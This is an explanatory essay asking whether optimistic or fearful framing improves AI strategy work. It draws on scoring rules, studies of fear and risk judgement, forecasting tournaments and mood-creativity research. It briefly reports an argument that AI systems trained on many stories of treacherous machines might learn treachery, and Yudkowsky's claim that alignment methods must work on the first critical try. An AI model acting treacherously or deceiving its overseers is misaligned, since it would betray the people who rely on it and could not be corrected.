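# Does optimistic or fearful framing change the quality of AI strategy work?

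## What is being claimed, and how could it be tested?

AI strategy is the work of deciding in advance how governments, companies and researchers should act as artificial intelligence becomes more capable. It includes forecasts (how soon, how likely), proposals (what to build, fund or forbid) and scenarios (stories about how the future could unfold). Some people who do this work want planners to start with a future worth having and work out how to reach it, while others want them to start with what could go wrong and work out how to prevent it. AI companies and governments use both approaches in their strategy documents, and people on both sides believe that the right starting point leads to better work.

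That belief can be tested, at least in part, but the test depends on what "start" and "better" mean, and its advocates rarely define either word.

### The case for starting from hope

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, address researchers who have become pessimistic about AI. They contrast a Pew survey, in which 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have positive effects on society, with a 2023 survey of 232 scientists, in which nearly three times as many were concerned as were excited about generative AI in daily life. They agree that AI does harm, and their list includes deepfakes, more precise warfare, underpaid data labellers, energy use and the concentration of power in large companies. But they worry that the people best placed to steer AI will conclude that it is "a lost cause" and leave the steering to someone else. They ask scientists to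 keep documenting and resisting harmful uses, and also to describe and build good ones, such as translation for neglected languages or tools that help policymakers hear from more constituents. They support the claim that a positive picture moves people to act with an analogy to climate campaigning, and they offer no experiment.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, has put money and effort into promoting a similar idea. Its *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* describes hopeful stories as "compass and catalyst" for innovation, with *Star Trek* as the model, and criticises the abundance of dystopias and scarcity of good futures. The institute has run a worldbuilding contest, a screenwriting competition and a course in which students design scenarios for 2035. But it also presents bad futures alongside good ones in the 13 scenarios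 on its site *Tomorrow's AI*.

Rudolf and Florence go further in *Positive visions for AI*, a forum essay from July 2024, and suggest that attention to catastrophe can help cause it. They compare this to the story of Oedipus, whose father fulfilled a prophecy by trying to escape it. First, they argue that warnings about a dangerous technology draw ambitious people to it. They mention that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited the AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky with getting him interested in AI. Second, AI systems learn from what people write about AI, so many descriptions of treacherous machines might teach them to be treacherous.

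These arguments are mostly about morale and influence. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* is a forum essay about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It gives two other reasons to describe good futures. First, a planner with a destination in mind can reason backwards to the decisions and institutions that would lead there, whereas "not catastrophe" covers so many different worlds that it gives hardly any direction. Second, a civilisation could avoid every obvious disaster and still end up far short of what was possible. The essay also mentions morale, saying that catastrophe-centred thinking paralyses some people. It concedes that positive visions have a serious weakness, because they tend to describe an end state and skip the dangerous period before it.

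The complaint that positive scenarios are scarce has some anecdotal support. The person who asked *Are there any semi-detailed future scenarios where we win* on the forum LessWrong could name several detailed stories of AI going badly but had real trouble picturing a realistic path to a good outcome, and found that disturbing.

### The case for starting from danger

The other side's main argument is about irreversible mistakes. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that, if it happened, would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently curtail its potential. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but that method fails when there is no recovering from the first error. Bostrom therefore argues that people have to look for such dangers in advance and accept the sacrifices of acting early, relying on foresight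 alone.

Yudkowsky applies this to AI in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, last updated in May 2025. He argues that engineers can learn a great deal from weak systems because a weak system that misbehaves does not kill its operators. At some level of capability, he argues, that stops being true, and the methods have to work on what he calls the "first critical try". He would expect people to solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. The difficulty is that they have only one attempt, and some problems may not appear until it is under way.

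Both writers add a claim about psychology. Bostrom thinks existential risks are neglected partly because people are averse to thinking hard about a depressing topic. He also thinks that because nobody has lived through such a disaster, the collective fear response is probably badly matched to its size. Yudkowsky complains that organisations trying to build AGI look for flaws in their plans less diligently than engineers double-check an ordinary bridge. In the surviving world he imagines, the key people look for holes in their own plans rather than leaving the job to critics.

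Neither of them recommends gloom for its own sake. Bostrom says the point is to improve the odds by looking soberly at what could go wrong, not "to wallow in gloom and doom."

The two complaints are oddly alike. Bostrom thinks planners neglect bad futures because they are unpleasant, and the hopeful writers think planners neglect good ones because disaster has taken up all the attention. Both could be right about different groups at different times, since Bostrom was writing more than twenty years earlier, when hardly anyone worked on the subject. Both are claims about which futures a group of planners leaves out, and an outsider can check that.

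### Frame, mood, forecast and message

Much of the confusion comes from using "optimistic" and "pessimistic" for four separate things.

The *frame* is the way someone poses the planning task, with the facts held the same. Suppose two teams receive the same briefing on a new AI system. The first has to list ways the system could harm the public within ten years and propose defences. The second has to describe the best use the public could make of it within ten years and propose how to achieve it.

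*Mood* is how the planners feel while they work, which a frame may or may not change. People can discuss disasters cheerfully over lunch, and an assignment to imagine utopia can depress a team that does not believe in it. Mood can do damage through what the economist Tyler Cowen in 2011 called the "fallacy of mood affiliation", in which people first choose an attitude, often optimism or pessimism, and then collect opinions that suit it. A critic at Econlib accepted the idea but argued that Cowen's definition does not fit three of his own four examples. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, replies in *The Meaning of Mood* that mood can also be evidence. Someone who sincerely believed that fossil fuels were a grave danger would be sad about it, because the world would have to give up something of great value, so an activist who shows no sadness gives listeners some reason for suspicion. Caplan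 restricts this to listeners who lack the time or knowledge to examine the claims directly. Anyone who can examine the claims should do so and ignore the moods, which is a fair rule for judging strategy work too.

The *content of the forecast* is what the planners conclude, and a gloomy conclusion can be correct. A reader who rejects Yudkowsky's extremely gloomy conclusion has to find a fault in its premises, such as the premise that a first failure would be final, because the gloom isn't evidence either way. The content also doesn't follow from the frame. Schneier and Sanders hold a fairly dark view of the present but recommend a hopeful frame.

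The last type is the *message given to the public*, which aims to change what people do and treats accuracy as one consideration among several. The philosopher Hans Jonas said so openly in a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. This is a sound defence of warnings, but it makes them hard to score, because a prediction looks wrong if the warning works. A partial remedy is to ask for two probabilities, one if people act on the warning and one if they don't, though only the one for the case that occurs can be scored. Rudolf and Florence have the opposite worry, about predictions that bring on the thing predicted, and the same remedy applies.

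A message can persuade people without being good analysis. For example, an organisation might find that legislators respond to a stated risk of 25% but ignore one of 10%. If the real figure is 10%, the organisation's own planners still need to know that, or they will spend money on the wrong defences.

Once the four are separated, much of the hopeful case concerns the message. Inspiring stories may recruit scientists and move voters, but a hopeful frame could still do nothing to improve anyone's forecasts. Fewer arguments concern the quality of the work. These are that reasoning back from a good outcome makes the decisions along the way clearer, that planners avoid thinking about unpleasant possibilities, and that confident builders stop looking for flaws. The natural way to test them is an experiment like the one with the two teams. Researchers would assign the frames at random, record mood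 separately to learn whether any effect comes from feelings or from the assignment itself, and compare the work.

### Three measures of quality

The first thing to compare is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated planner gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten of them occur. But a forecaster who knows that it rains on a third of days can say "33%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) therefore pair calibration with sharpness, meaning how close the stated probabilities are to 0% or 100%, and explain that a scoring rule combines the two in one number. They also require the rule to be "proper", meaning that no forecaster can score better on average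 than one who reports the true probability. Otherwise the rule would reward exaggeration, which would invalidate a comparison of optimistic and fearful framing.

The next thing to measure is the quality of ideas. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton notes in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* that the most common definition of creativity has two parts, originality and usefulness. Counting ideas is not enough, because the total would include useful but obvious proposals, such as "invest in safety research," that every team will produce. Rating novelty alone would give high scores to original but useless proposals, such as governing AI by astrology. In AI strategy, usefulness is harder to judge than originality because nobody can try out most of the proposals soon. Judges have to rate them instead, and they should not know which team worked under which frame, because their own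 moods and sympathies could affect their ratings.

Scenario coverage is how much of the range of relevant futures a plan considers. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects the usual criteria for scenarios. Each should be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision and challenging to what the organisation expects. The scenarios in a set should also differ in structure, rather than being variations on one base case. By that last criterion, twenty stories of AI takeover or twenty stories of abundance may cover very little.

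The difficulty is knowing the full range of possible outcomes. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate its size with possible wars among six countries. Six countries make 15 pairs, and each pair is either at war or at peace, so there are 32,768 combinations. A workshop normally writes three to five narratives. Their program searched for every outcome that its model allowed within five events, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. It returned eight scenarios, and each of the three wars that broke out among those countries by the start of 2026 appeared at the end of one of them. The scenarios in a companion study of shipping routes included the Suez Canal blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of container ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. One workable way to measure coverage, then, is to write down the set of scenarios, wait, and check whether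 it included what happened. However, the program can find only futures built from events that somebody thought to put in the model.

Where a simulation exists, planners can score a scenario with two fractions. In *REDS* (2019), a paper on extracting scenarios from simulation models, coverage is the share of all cases of interest that a scenario captures, and density is the share of captured cases that are of interest. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs end in a crisis, and a scenario ("demand is high and supply is slow") captures 250 runs, of which 150 end in a crisis. Its coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and its density is 150/250, or 60%. The scenario "anything might happen" captures all 1,000 runs, so its coverage is 100% but its density is only 20%. Because planners can always get high coverage by being vague, a fair comparison between frames has to use both figures.

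No trustworthy simulation of advanced AI exists. The nearest substitute is a reference list of futures that other people draw up beforehand, ideally a group with both hopeful and worried members. Abdelwahed and colleagues treat a scenario as an account of how present conditions might unfold into a particular future. By that definition, a hopeful vision of AGI is not yet a scenario if it leaves out the transition, which is the part the LessWrong questioner was asking for.

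The three measures can also conflict. A team told to look for dangers may list many that the other team misses, which improves its coverage, but overestimate the probability of each, which worsens its calibration. So there may be no single answer to whether a frame improves the work.

### A worked example

Even if we judge only forecasts, the scoring rule can determine which framing does better. Suppose an event that planners want to avoid has a true chance of 10%. A calibrated forecaster puts it at 10%, a fearful one at 25% and a hopeful one at 2%.

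The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The fearful forecaster scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 if the event happens and 0.25² = 0.0625 if it does not. Weighting these by the true chances gives an expected score of 0.1 × 0.5625 + 0.9 × 0.0625 = 0.1125. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) shows that the expected score also equals the squared error in the probability plus p(1 − p), where p is the true chance. Here p(1 − p) is 0.09, which is the calibrated forecaster's score and the lowest any forecaster can expect. The fearful forecaster is off by 15 percentage points, which adds 0.0225. The hopeful forecaster is off by 8 points, which adds 0.0064 for a total of 0.0964, so the fearful forecaster does worse by this measure.

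*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the logarithmic score depends on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The score is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so lower is again better. If the event happens, the fearful forecaster scores 1.39 and the hopeful one 3.91. If it does not, they score 0.288 and 0.020. The weighted averages are about 0.325 for the calibrated forecaster, 0.398 for the fearful one and 0.409 for the hopeful one, so this time the hopeful forecaster does worst.

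| Forecast | Brier, true chance 10% | Logarithmic, true chance 10% | Brier, true chance 25% | Logarithmic, true chance 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (hopeful) | 0.0964 | 0.409 | 0.2404 | 0.993 |
| 10% | 0.0900 | 0.325 | 0.2100 | 0.655 |
| 25% (fearful) | 0.1125 | 0.398 | 0.1875 | 0.562 |

The reversal occurs because the two scores measure distance differently. The Brier score depends on differences, and 2% is closer to the true 10% than 25% is. The logarithmic score depends on ratios, and 2% is too low by a factor of 5, while 25% is too high by a factor of only 2.5. Machete proves that the two scores can rank the same pair of forecasts in opposite orders. In this example, they do so whenever the fearful forecast is between 18% and about 26%.

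In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) uses almost the same numbers, a true chance of one in ten with forecasts of zero and one quarter. The forecast of zero gets the better Brier score. Jewson finds this absurd, since that forecaster has ruled out something that happens in one trial out of ten, and wants meteorologists to stop using the score altogether. Serafini and colleagues instead think the choice of score should depend on the task. The logarithmic score may suit an alarm system, where misplaced certainty could lead to deaths, and the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. That seems the better position, and it supports using the logarithmic score for irreversible harms.

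The logarithmic score heavily penalises near-certainty that turns out to be misplaced, whether the forecaster is an optimist or a pessimist. Suppose a cure for a disease has a true chance of 10%. A forecaster who says 2% is too pessimistic, and receives the same expected penalty as an optimist who says 2% for a disaster with a true chance of 10%.

If the true chance of the unwelcome event is instead 25%, the fearful forecaster is the calibrated one and has the best score under both rules, as the right-hand columns of the table show. The forecaster who said 10% is now too hopeful. Each forecaster's forecast, frame and mood are the same in both cases, so nobody can judge the quality of a forecast from its tone.

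In practice, researchers don't know the true chance and have only noisy outcomes. When the true chance is 10%, the event fails to happen nine times out of ten, and each time the hopeful forecaster gets the best score. Serafini and colleagues therefore put a confidence interval around the difference between two scores and do not name a winner when the interval includes zero. Their variance formula gives a rough estimate of how much evidence the example would require. The expected gap in Brier score between the fearful and the calibrated forecaster reaches twice its standard error only after about 64 independent events. For the hopeful forecaster, whose error is smaller, it takes about 225.

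Few AI strategists have made that many forecasts whose outcomes are now known, and the events are rarely independent. The method fails entirely for the worst outcome, human extinction. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that only a fool would bet on it, because the winner could never collect.

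## Do fear and optimism make forecasts more or less accurate?

Psychologists who studied the subject long assumed that a bad mood makes people's forecasts gloomier and a good mood makes them rosier. *Beyond valence* (Lerner and Keltner, 2000) describes a 1983 experiment that supported this assumption. Johnson and Tversky gave people newspaper stories that raised or lowered their mood, then asked how many people die each year from causes such as heart attacks. Those who had read the depressing stories gave higher numbers.

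Lerner and Keltner thought this account too simple. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but few people would expect a frightened leader and an angry one to make the same decisions. If Lerner and Keltner are right, a strategist who is frightened of AI could make quite different forecasts from one who is angry with AI companies, even though both feel bad.

### Why fear and anger might pull in opposite directions

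Lerner and Keltner's appraisal-tendency framework starts from research in which people recalled emotional experiences and rated how pleasant, predictable and controllable the events behind them were, among other things. Frightening events seemed unpredictable and controlled by circumstances. People who recalled being angry felt sure about what had happened and thought a person, rather than circumstances, had caused it.

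Lerner and Keltner then propose that an emotion inclines people to interpret later events as they did the one that caused it, even if the events are unrelated, until they have dealt with the cause. Risk researchers had already found that people judge hazards to be greater when they seem uncertain and uncontrollable. Fear should therefore raise risk estimates, and anger should lower them. A planner frightened by a near crash on the way to work would rate a cyberattack as more likely, while one angered by another driver would rate it as less likely. Both emotions are incidental because the drive has no bearing on cyberattacks.

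Lerner and Keltner tested this in four studies in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). In the largest, 601 students compared their own chances of various future events with their peers' chances. The paper reports that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and avoided gambles, while angry people made optimistic estimates and accepted them. Angry participants' estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. The pattern also appeared when the researchers induced fear or anger, which is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of anxious and angry personalities.

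### What a replication confirmed

The 2001 paper had almost 5,000 citations before anyone published a direct replication. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of the original four studies as a registered report, which means that reviewers accepted the plan before data collection began. Lu and colleagues had some doubts about the original statistics because a few results had narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and one study had compared only people with extreme scores.

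Lu and colleagues surveyed 780 American online workers about how fearful, angry, happy and hopeful they generally are. The workers then rated their own chances of 23 events, from having a heart attack to doubling their income, compared with those of similar workers. The results supported the framework for overall optimism and for optimism about good and ambiguous events, but not for optimism about bad events or willingness to gamble. Lu and colleagues left out the fourth study, which induced emotions, so their results are about temperament and can't show that fear causes pessimism.

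The table gives the direction of each link when the analysis includes all four emotions, so each row compares people who are alike on the other three.

| People who are generally more... | Rate good events as | Rate bad events as |
|---|---|---|
| Fearful | no clear difference | more likely |
| Angry | more likely | more likely |
| Happy | no clear difference | less likely |
| Hopeful | more likely | no clear difference |

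When hope was left out of the analysis, fearful people also rated good events as less likely, and happy people rated them as more likely. This is the version of the analysis that fits the framework.

The right-hand column is the relevant one for people whose job is to think about dangers, and its results fit the older view better than the new one. Fear and anger were both associated with pessimism, and happiness with optimism. The overall result for anger also needs a qualification. In the simple correlations, angrier people were slightly less optimistic. Anger was associated with optimism only when Lu and colleagues compared people with equal levels of fear and happiness, and in real life angry people tend to be fearful and unhappy too.

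The framework groups hope, the new addition, with fear because both involve uncertainty and little control, and Lu and colleagues expected the two to have similar effects on judgements of ambiguous events. Instead, hopeful people were more optimistic about these events. The most useful finding for hopeful and fearful planning may be that hopeful people expected more good events but not fewer bad ones, provided they were no happier or less fearful than the people they were compared with. Across the whole sample, the correlation between optimism about good events and optimism about bad events was almost exactly zero. These are therefore two separate tendencies, and a strategist could expect both great benefits and great harm from AI without inconsistency.

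Lerner and Keltner also thought that emotions would matter most when events are ambiguous, which would make forecasts about advanced AI especially prone to their influence. The replication found this pattern when it used the original classification of events. But when Lu and colleagues reclassified the events by how certain and controllable their own participants found them, fear's link was about as strong for ambiguous events as for unambiguous ones. Anger's link was still stronger for ambiguous events, but six of the seven events in the new ambiguous group were good ones, so this result may only repeat what the table already shows.

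Participants also chose between two responses to a pandemic, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. Angry people preferred the gamble somewhat more, and fear made no detectable difference. This part of the study also varied the frame in the strict sense, by showing participants the same figures once as lives saved and once as lives lost. Lu and colleagues report no framing effect, but the frame probably did change these choices, whatever people's temperaments. The average preference for the gamble was clearly higher when the problem was about losing lives (3.61 out of 6) than when it was about saving them (2.80). Their test seems to have estimated the effect for someone who scores zero on every emotion scale, which is impossible because the scales start at one.

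Chris Chambers, who handled the peer review, began the title of his recommendation with *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, which is a fair summary. The framework's link between fear and pessimism has held up best.

### How large is the effect of fear?

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) is a meta-analysis that pools 136 results from 50 articles, covering 68 separate samples and 9,544 participants. Some studies measured people's usual level of fear or anxiety, and others induced it, for example with film clips or frightening memories. On average, fear was correlated with fewer risky choices and higher risk estimates (r = 0.22).

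A correlation of 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring 0.22 gives about 0.05, so differences in fear account for roughly 5% of the variation in how people judge or take risks. If fear and risk estimates both follow a bell curve, about 57% of the more fearful half of a large group would also be in the half with the higher estimates, compared with 50% if there were no link. The tendency is real, but too weak for anyone to tell from a single forecast whether the forecaster was frightened.

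The 0.22 figure combines choices with estimates. For estimates of likelihood alone, which are closest to forecasting, the average was 0.17 across individual results and 0.22 across independent samples. When experiments induced the fear, the average for choices and estimates combined was 0.15 across individual results and 0.16 across independent samples. These induced-fear figures are more relevant to framing, because an organisation can choose how it poses a planning task more easily than it can choose its planners' temperaments. At r = 0.15, the 57% above falls to about 55%.

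The results behind these averages differed greatly between studies, from −0.52 to 0.84, and in a few studies the more fearful people took significantly more risks. Wake and colleagues could explain little of this variation. The link between fear and caution was stronger in people with clinical anxiety and in tasks with real rewards, but it varied widely even there. More intense fear did not bring larger effects, which counts against the idea that caution rises steadily with fear. If anger lowers risk estimates, frightened people should differ more from angry people than from calm ones. On average they differed slightly less, but few studies compared fear with anger, and the difference could be due to chance.

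A more recent experiment raises doubts about part of the average. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) tested 7,000 people online, using film clips to make some of them happy, calm, sad, angry or afraid before a gambling task with real money. The clips changed people's emotions strongly but had no detectable effect on how much risk they took. This agrees with what Lu and colleagues found for fear and gambling. But choosing a gamble isn't the same as estimating a probability, and the evidence linking fear to higher estimates is stronger than the evidence linking it to cautious choices.

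### Fear of the subject itself

Nearly all of this research concerns incidental emotion. A strategist's fear of AI is integral, meaning that AI itself causes it, and the two kinds of emotion may affect judgment differently. Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, pooled eight experiments with 5,336 participants. The experimenters aroused fear or anger about a threat, then asked some questions about that threat and others about something else. Anger lowered people's estimates of unrelated risks, as the framework implies, but raised their estimates of the risk they were angry about. Where the two kinds of emotion had effects in the same direction, the effect of integral emotion was larger.

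Someone angry at AI companies for their recklessness will probably give higher estimates of AI risk, though Lerner and Keltner's experiments would suggest lower ones. The modest figures from Wake and colleagues may also understate how much fear of AI shifts estimates about AI.

Integral fear, which comes from the subject being judged, can be a reasonable response to evidence. If people study the evidence, conclude that a disaster is likely and then become frightened, fear will be strongly linked to high estimates without having distorted them. Surveys of worried and unworried AI experts can't show whether this happened or fear pushed the estimates up, but experiments that randomly assign frames can.

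Even when a frightening frame changes people's judgments, it may not do so by frightening them. In *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024) showed each volunteer a video about the Great Barrier Reef, a tense scene from the horror film *The Shining*, or real news coverage of "mad cow disease" in Britain. They then asked how much the volunteers valued lotteries that paid £12 or nothing. The news coverage changed valuations more than the horror film did, especially for a lottery with unknown odds, and both changed only men's valuations. The volunteers' reports of fear did not predict their valuations. For the news coverage, Masters and colleagues found no reliable link between valuations and any of the emotions they measured.

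A briefing about AI disasters is much more like the news coverage than the horror film. It might change readers' estimates through the information it brings to mind, and keeping them calm would not prevent that.

### When a shifted estimate is a better one

These studies show that fear and optimism shift people's estimates. Whether the shift makes an estimate more accurate depends on the true answer and the forecaster's initial estimate, and most of the research accounts for neither. It has no known outcomes to check estimates against, unlike research on financial analysts, which can compare analysts' moods with the accuracy of their forecasts.

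Suppose the true chance of a serious AI accident within five years is 20%, and a frightening briefing raises everyone's estimate by six percentage points. A forecaster who started at 10% moves to 16%, and the error shrinks from ten points to four. A forecaster who started at 20% was right and is now six points too high. One who started at 18% moves to 24%, and the error grows from two points to four.

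Let *e* be the forecaster's starting error, the estimate minus the true chance, and let *d* be the upward shift caused by fear. The squared error, which matters for the Brier score, changes from e² to (e + d)². The difference is d(2e + d), which is negative only if e is below −d/2. So fear helps forecasters who started too low by more than half of the shift, here those who started below 17%, and harms everyone else. If a whole team shifts by the same amount, its average score improves only if its average estimate was too low by more than half of the shift. Hope shifts estimates down, so it helps only forecasters who started too high by more than half of the shift.

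Fearful framing could therefore make forecasts more accurate in a complacent organisation and less accurate in an anxious one. If an experiment in a complacent organisation showed that it helped, an anxious organisation could not use that result to decide whether to adopt it.

In the replication, participants compared their chances with those of similar people on a scale from −4 to 4, where 0 meant the same chance. On average, they rated themselves 1.28 points less likely than their peers to suffer bad events and 0.85 points less likely to enjoy good ones. A group's ratings should generally average about 0, so the participants as a group seem to have been too optimistic about bad events and too pessimistic about good ones. More fearful participants were more pessimistic about both, which put their ratings closer to 0 for bad events and further from it for good ones. This comparison is only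 suggestive, because most people really can be safer than average if a few face very high risks, and fearful people may have good reasons for expecting trouble. But it shows how the same temperament could go with better judgement on some questions and worse judgement on others.

### Are gloomy people more realistic?

If most people are too optimistic, gloomy people might be more accurate on the whole. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment published in 1979 by the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, described in the New York Times article *Sadder but Wiser?* (Barry, 2022). Students chose whether to press a button, watched a light that flashed from time to time, and then judged how much control the button gave them over the light. Alloy and Abramson were testing the theory that depressed people underestimate their influence, but they found that depressed students judged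 it more accurately than the others did. The idea became known as depressive realism, and psychology courses taught it for decades.

The button task shows why such a result can be hard to interpret. If the light comes on 75% of the time whether or not anyone presses the button, people have no control over it, and a person who always feels powerless will give the right answer without having noticed anything about the light. If the button worked perfectly, that person would be very wrong. To establish realism, researchers have to show that gloomy people's judgements change with the actual amount of control.

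Later results have been weak. Barry reports that a 2012 meta-analysis of 75 studies found only a small overall effect, which depended on the studies' methods. In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues ran a new, preregistered version of the button-and-light task with 246 online workers and 134 students. They measured depressive symptoms and added a separate test of overconfidence. Depressive symptoms were not linked to realism in either task. According to Barry, in one of the two groups, people with more symptoms overestimated their control.

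Alloy told Barry that this was not a direct replication and that the original findings still stand. The new team asked participants about their control throughout the task, while the original study asked only at the end. They also screened for depression before the day of the task, so moods could have changed in between. They repeated only one of the four original experiments, the one Alloy says had the least robust results. Alloy's most interesting objection is that the new study found no illusion of control among people who were not depressed. Without that illusion, there was no optimistic bias for depression to correct, so the study may not have tested the theory under the conditions where it should apply.

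That defends the 1979 experiment, but not the popular idea that depressed people are more accurate about the world in general, which Alloy agrees is wrong. If depression helps only where cheerful people have an illusion, it doesn't improve accuracy in general. Neither side gives AI planners a reason to trust a forecast because the forecaster is unhappy, and depression is different from being worried about AI.

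### How much error is there to remove?

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) helps show how well people can forecast when they have good methods and regular feedback. It analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. The questions covered topics such as elections, nuclear tests and who would be the next pope. IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence services, sponsored the competition.

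Moore and colleagues found that the forecasters were only slightly overconfident, by about 3%. On simple averages, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time, a gap of about two points. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points. Training reduced that to 2.0, teamwork to 2.8 and the two together to 0.7. The trainers told people to check how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could and watch for common biases, including overconfidence.

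None of the lessons in that list concerned mood, and the benefit of a single hour of training lasted for the rest of the year. Nobody has compared training with a change of frame in one experiment, and the results from Wake and colleagues are on a different scale, so we can't say for certain which matters more. Still, there is good evidence that training and teams improve forecasts, and no comparable evidence for making planners more hopeful or more afraid.

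Overconfidence is also different from optimism. If forecasts made with 95% confidence come true 80% of the time, the people making them are overconfident, whether they predict war or peace. In the tournament, people expressed complete certainty in 7.8% of forecasts, and those came true only 84% of the time. Many of the worst misses came soon after a question opened, when there was little information. The same training might help both hopeful and fearful planners.

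AI strategists may not be as well calibrated as the tournament's forecasters. The tournament's questions generally had answers within a year and forecasters saw their scores regularly, whereas strategists may wait decades for an answer. IARPA also avoided events it thought were less than 10% or more than 90% likely, because they were too easy. Those are often the hard cases for AI strategists, since a 2% chance of catastrophe may call for very different policies than an 8% chance. Expertise may not make up for these differences. Forecasters who rated themselves as more expert on a question were hardly more accurate, and people in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first.

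## Does a good mood produce better ideas?

Planners also have to think of possible actions, and mood could affect their ideas even if it changes their forecasts only slightly. A good mood appears to have an advantage here. De Dreu, Baas and Nijstad (2008), in *Hedonic tone and activation level in the mood-creativity link*, quote earlier reviewers who considered it well established that good moods make people more flexible and creative.

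Most of the evidence comes from short experiments. Researchers put volunteers in a good mood with a small gift, a comedy clip or a happy memory, then give them a task such as listing uses for a brick. The researchers compare the answers with those of volunteers in another mood.

### Happy compared with what?

*A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2008) pooled 102 results from such experiments and from studies of people's existing moods. The table converts each of its three main correlations into the share of the variation in creativity that is associated with the difference in mood. It also converts each into the chance that a random person from the first group is more creative than a random person from the second, assuming the groups are equal in size and scores follow a bell curve.

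| Comparison | Correlation | Share of variation | Chance that the first person is more creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good mood against neutral | .15 | about 2% | 58% |
| Bad mood against neutral | −.03 | about 0.1% | 48% |
| Good mood against bad | .04 | about 0.2% | 52% |

Only the .15 effect, the one people usually quote, was statistically distinguishable from zero. It is about as large as the effect of induced fear on risk judgements. Ivcevic (2023), in *What is the role of emotions in creativity?*, calls the benefit of happy moods reliable but small and short-lived.

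The .04 correlation is more relevant to someone choosing between a hopeful and a fearful start. The .15 compares happy people with people in a neutral mood, so it would apply if the alternative to a hopeful briefing were a neutral one. An experiment would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .15, and about 2,450 to detect one of .04, which is too small a difference for any organisation to notice in its own teams' work.

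The three averages are also inconsistent. If happy people are .15 above neutral and unhappy people .03 below, happy people should be about .18 above unhappy people, but the direct comparison shows less than a quarter of that difference. This is probably because the averages come from different sets of experiments, with different tasks and different kinds of bad mood. Consistent with this, Davis (2009) found in a separate meta-analysis that the advantage of a good mood depended on the comparison mood and the type of task.

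### Which bad mood?

Baas and colleagues classify moods by how pleasant they are, how energised the person feels (activation), and whether the person is focused on gains or on avoiding losses. A student hoping for a top mark is focused on a gain, while one trying not to fail is focused on avoiding a loss. They classify sadness as gain-focused because it tends to follow missing out on something, and relaxation as loss-avoiding because it tends to follow the end of a threat.

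| Mood | Pleasant? | Activated? | Focus | Link with creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | yes | yes | gains | most positive |
| Relaxation | yes | no | avoiding losses | weaker than happiness |
| Sadness | no | no | gains | none |
| Fear and anxiety | no | yes | avoiding losses | negative |

The near-zero average for bad moods combines different results for sadness and fear. The negative link for fear was clearest when researchers measured flexibility, meaning how readily people move between different kinds of ideas. This is a problem for fearful planning, because a team that stays within one kind of idea will probably also consider a narrow range of scenarios.

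But the same three psychologists also have a theory in which fear is more likely to help. In their dual pathway model, people can reach original ideas through either flexibility or persistence. Persistence means working through one kind of idea until the obvious suggestions run out. De Dreu and colleagues give the example of someone looking for ways to improve public health, who starts by suggesting that people exercise more, keeps going, and eventually suggests computer keyboards that take effort to type on.

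Both routes require some arousal, which increases motivation and helps people hold more information in mind, although extreme arousal does harm. In the model, a pleasant mood signals safety and encourages exploration, while an unpleasant one signals a problem and encourages careful, sustained work. An excited team and a frightened team could therefore be equally original, the excited team by exploring a wider range of ideas and the frightened team by working through a few in depth.

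De Dreu and colleagues tested this on 58 students, who wrote about a time they had felt angry, happy, relaxed or sad. They then had eight minutes to suggest improvements to teaching in their psychology department. Coders sorted the ideas into seven categories and rated their originality from 1 to 5.

| Mood | Ideas | Categories used | Ideas per category | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 13.32 | 3.65 | 3.64 | 2.73 |
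| Happy | 11.88 | 4.01 | 2.96 | 2.77 |
| Relaxed | 10.42 | 3.46 | 3.01 | 2.26 |
| Sad | 10.16 | 3.56 | 2.85 | 2.06 |

The angry and happy students were about equally original, and more original than the others. The angry students also had the most ideas per category, as the model predicts. The happy students used slightly more categories, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

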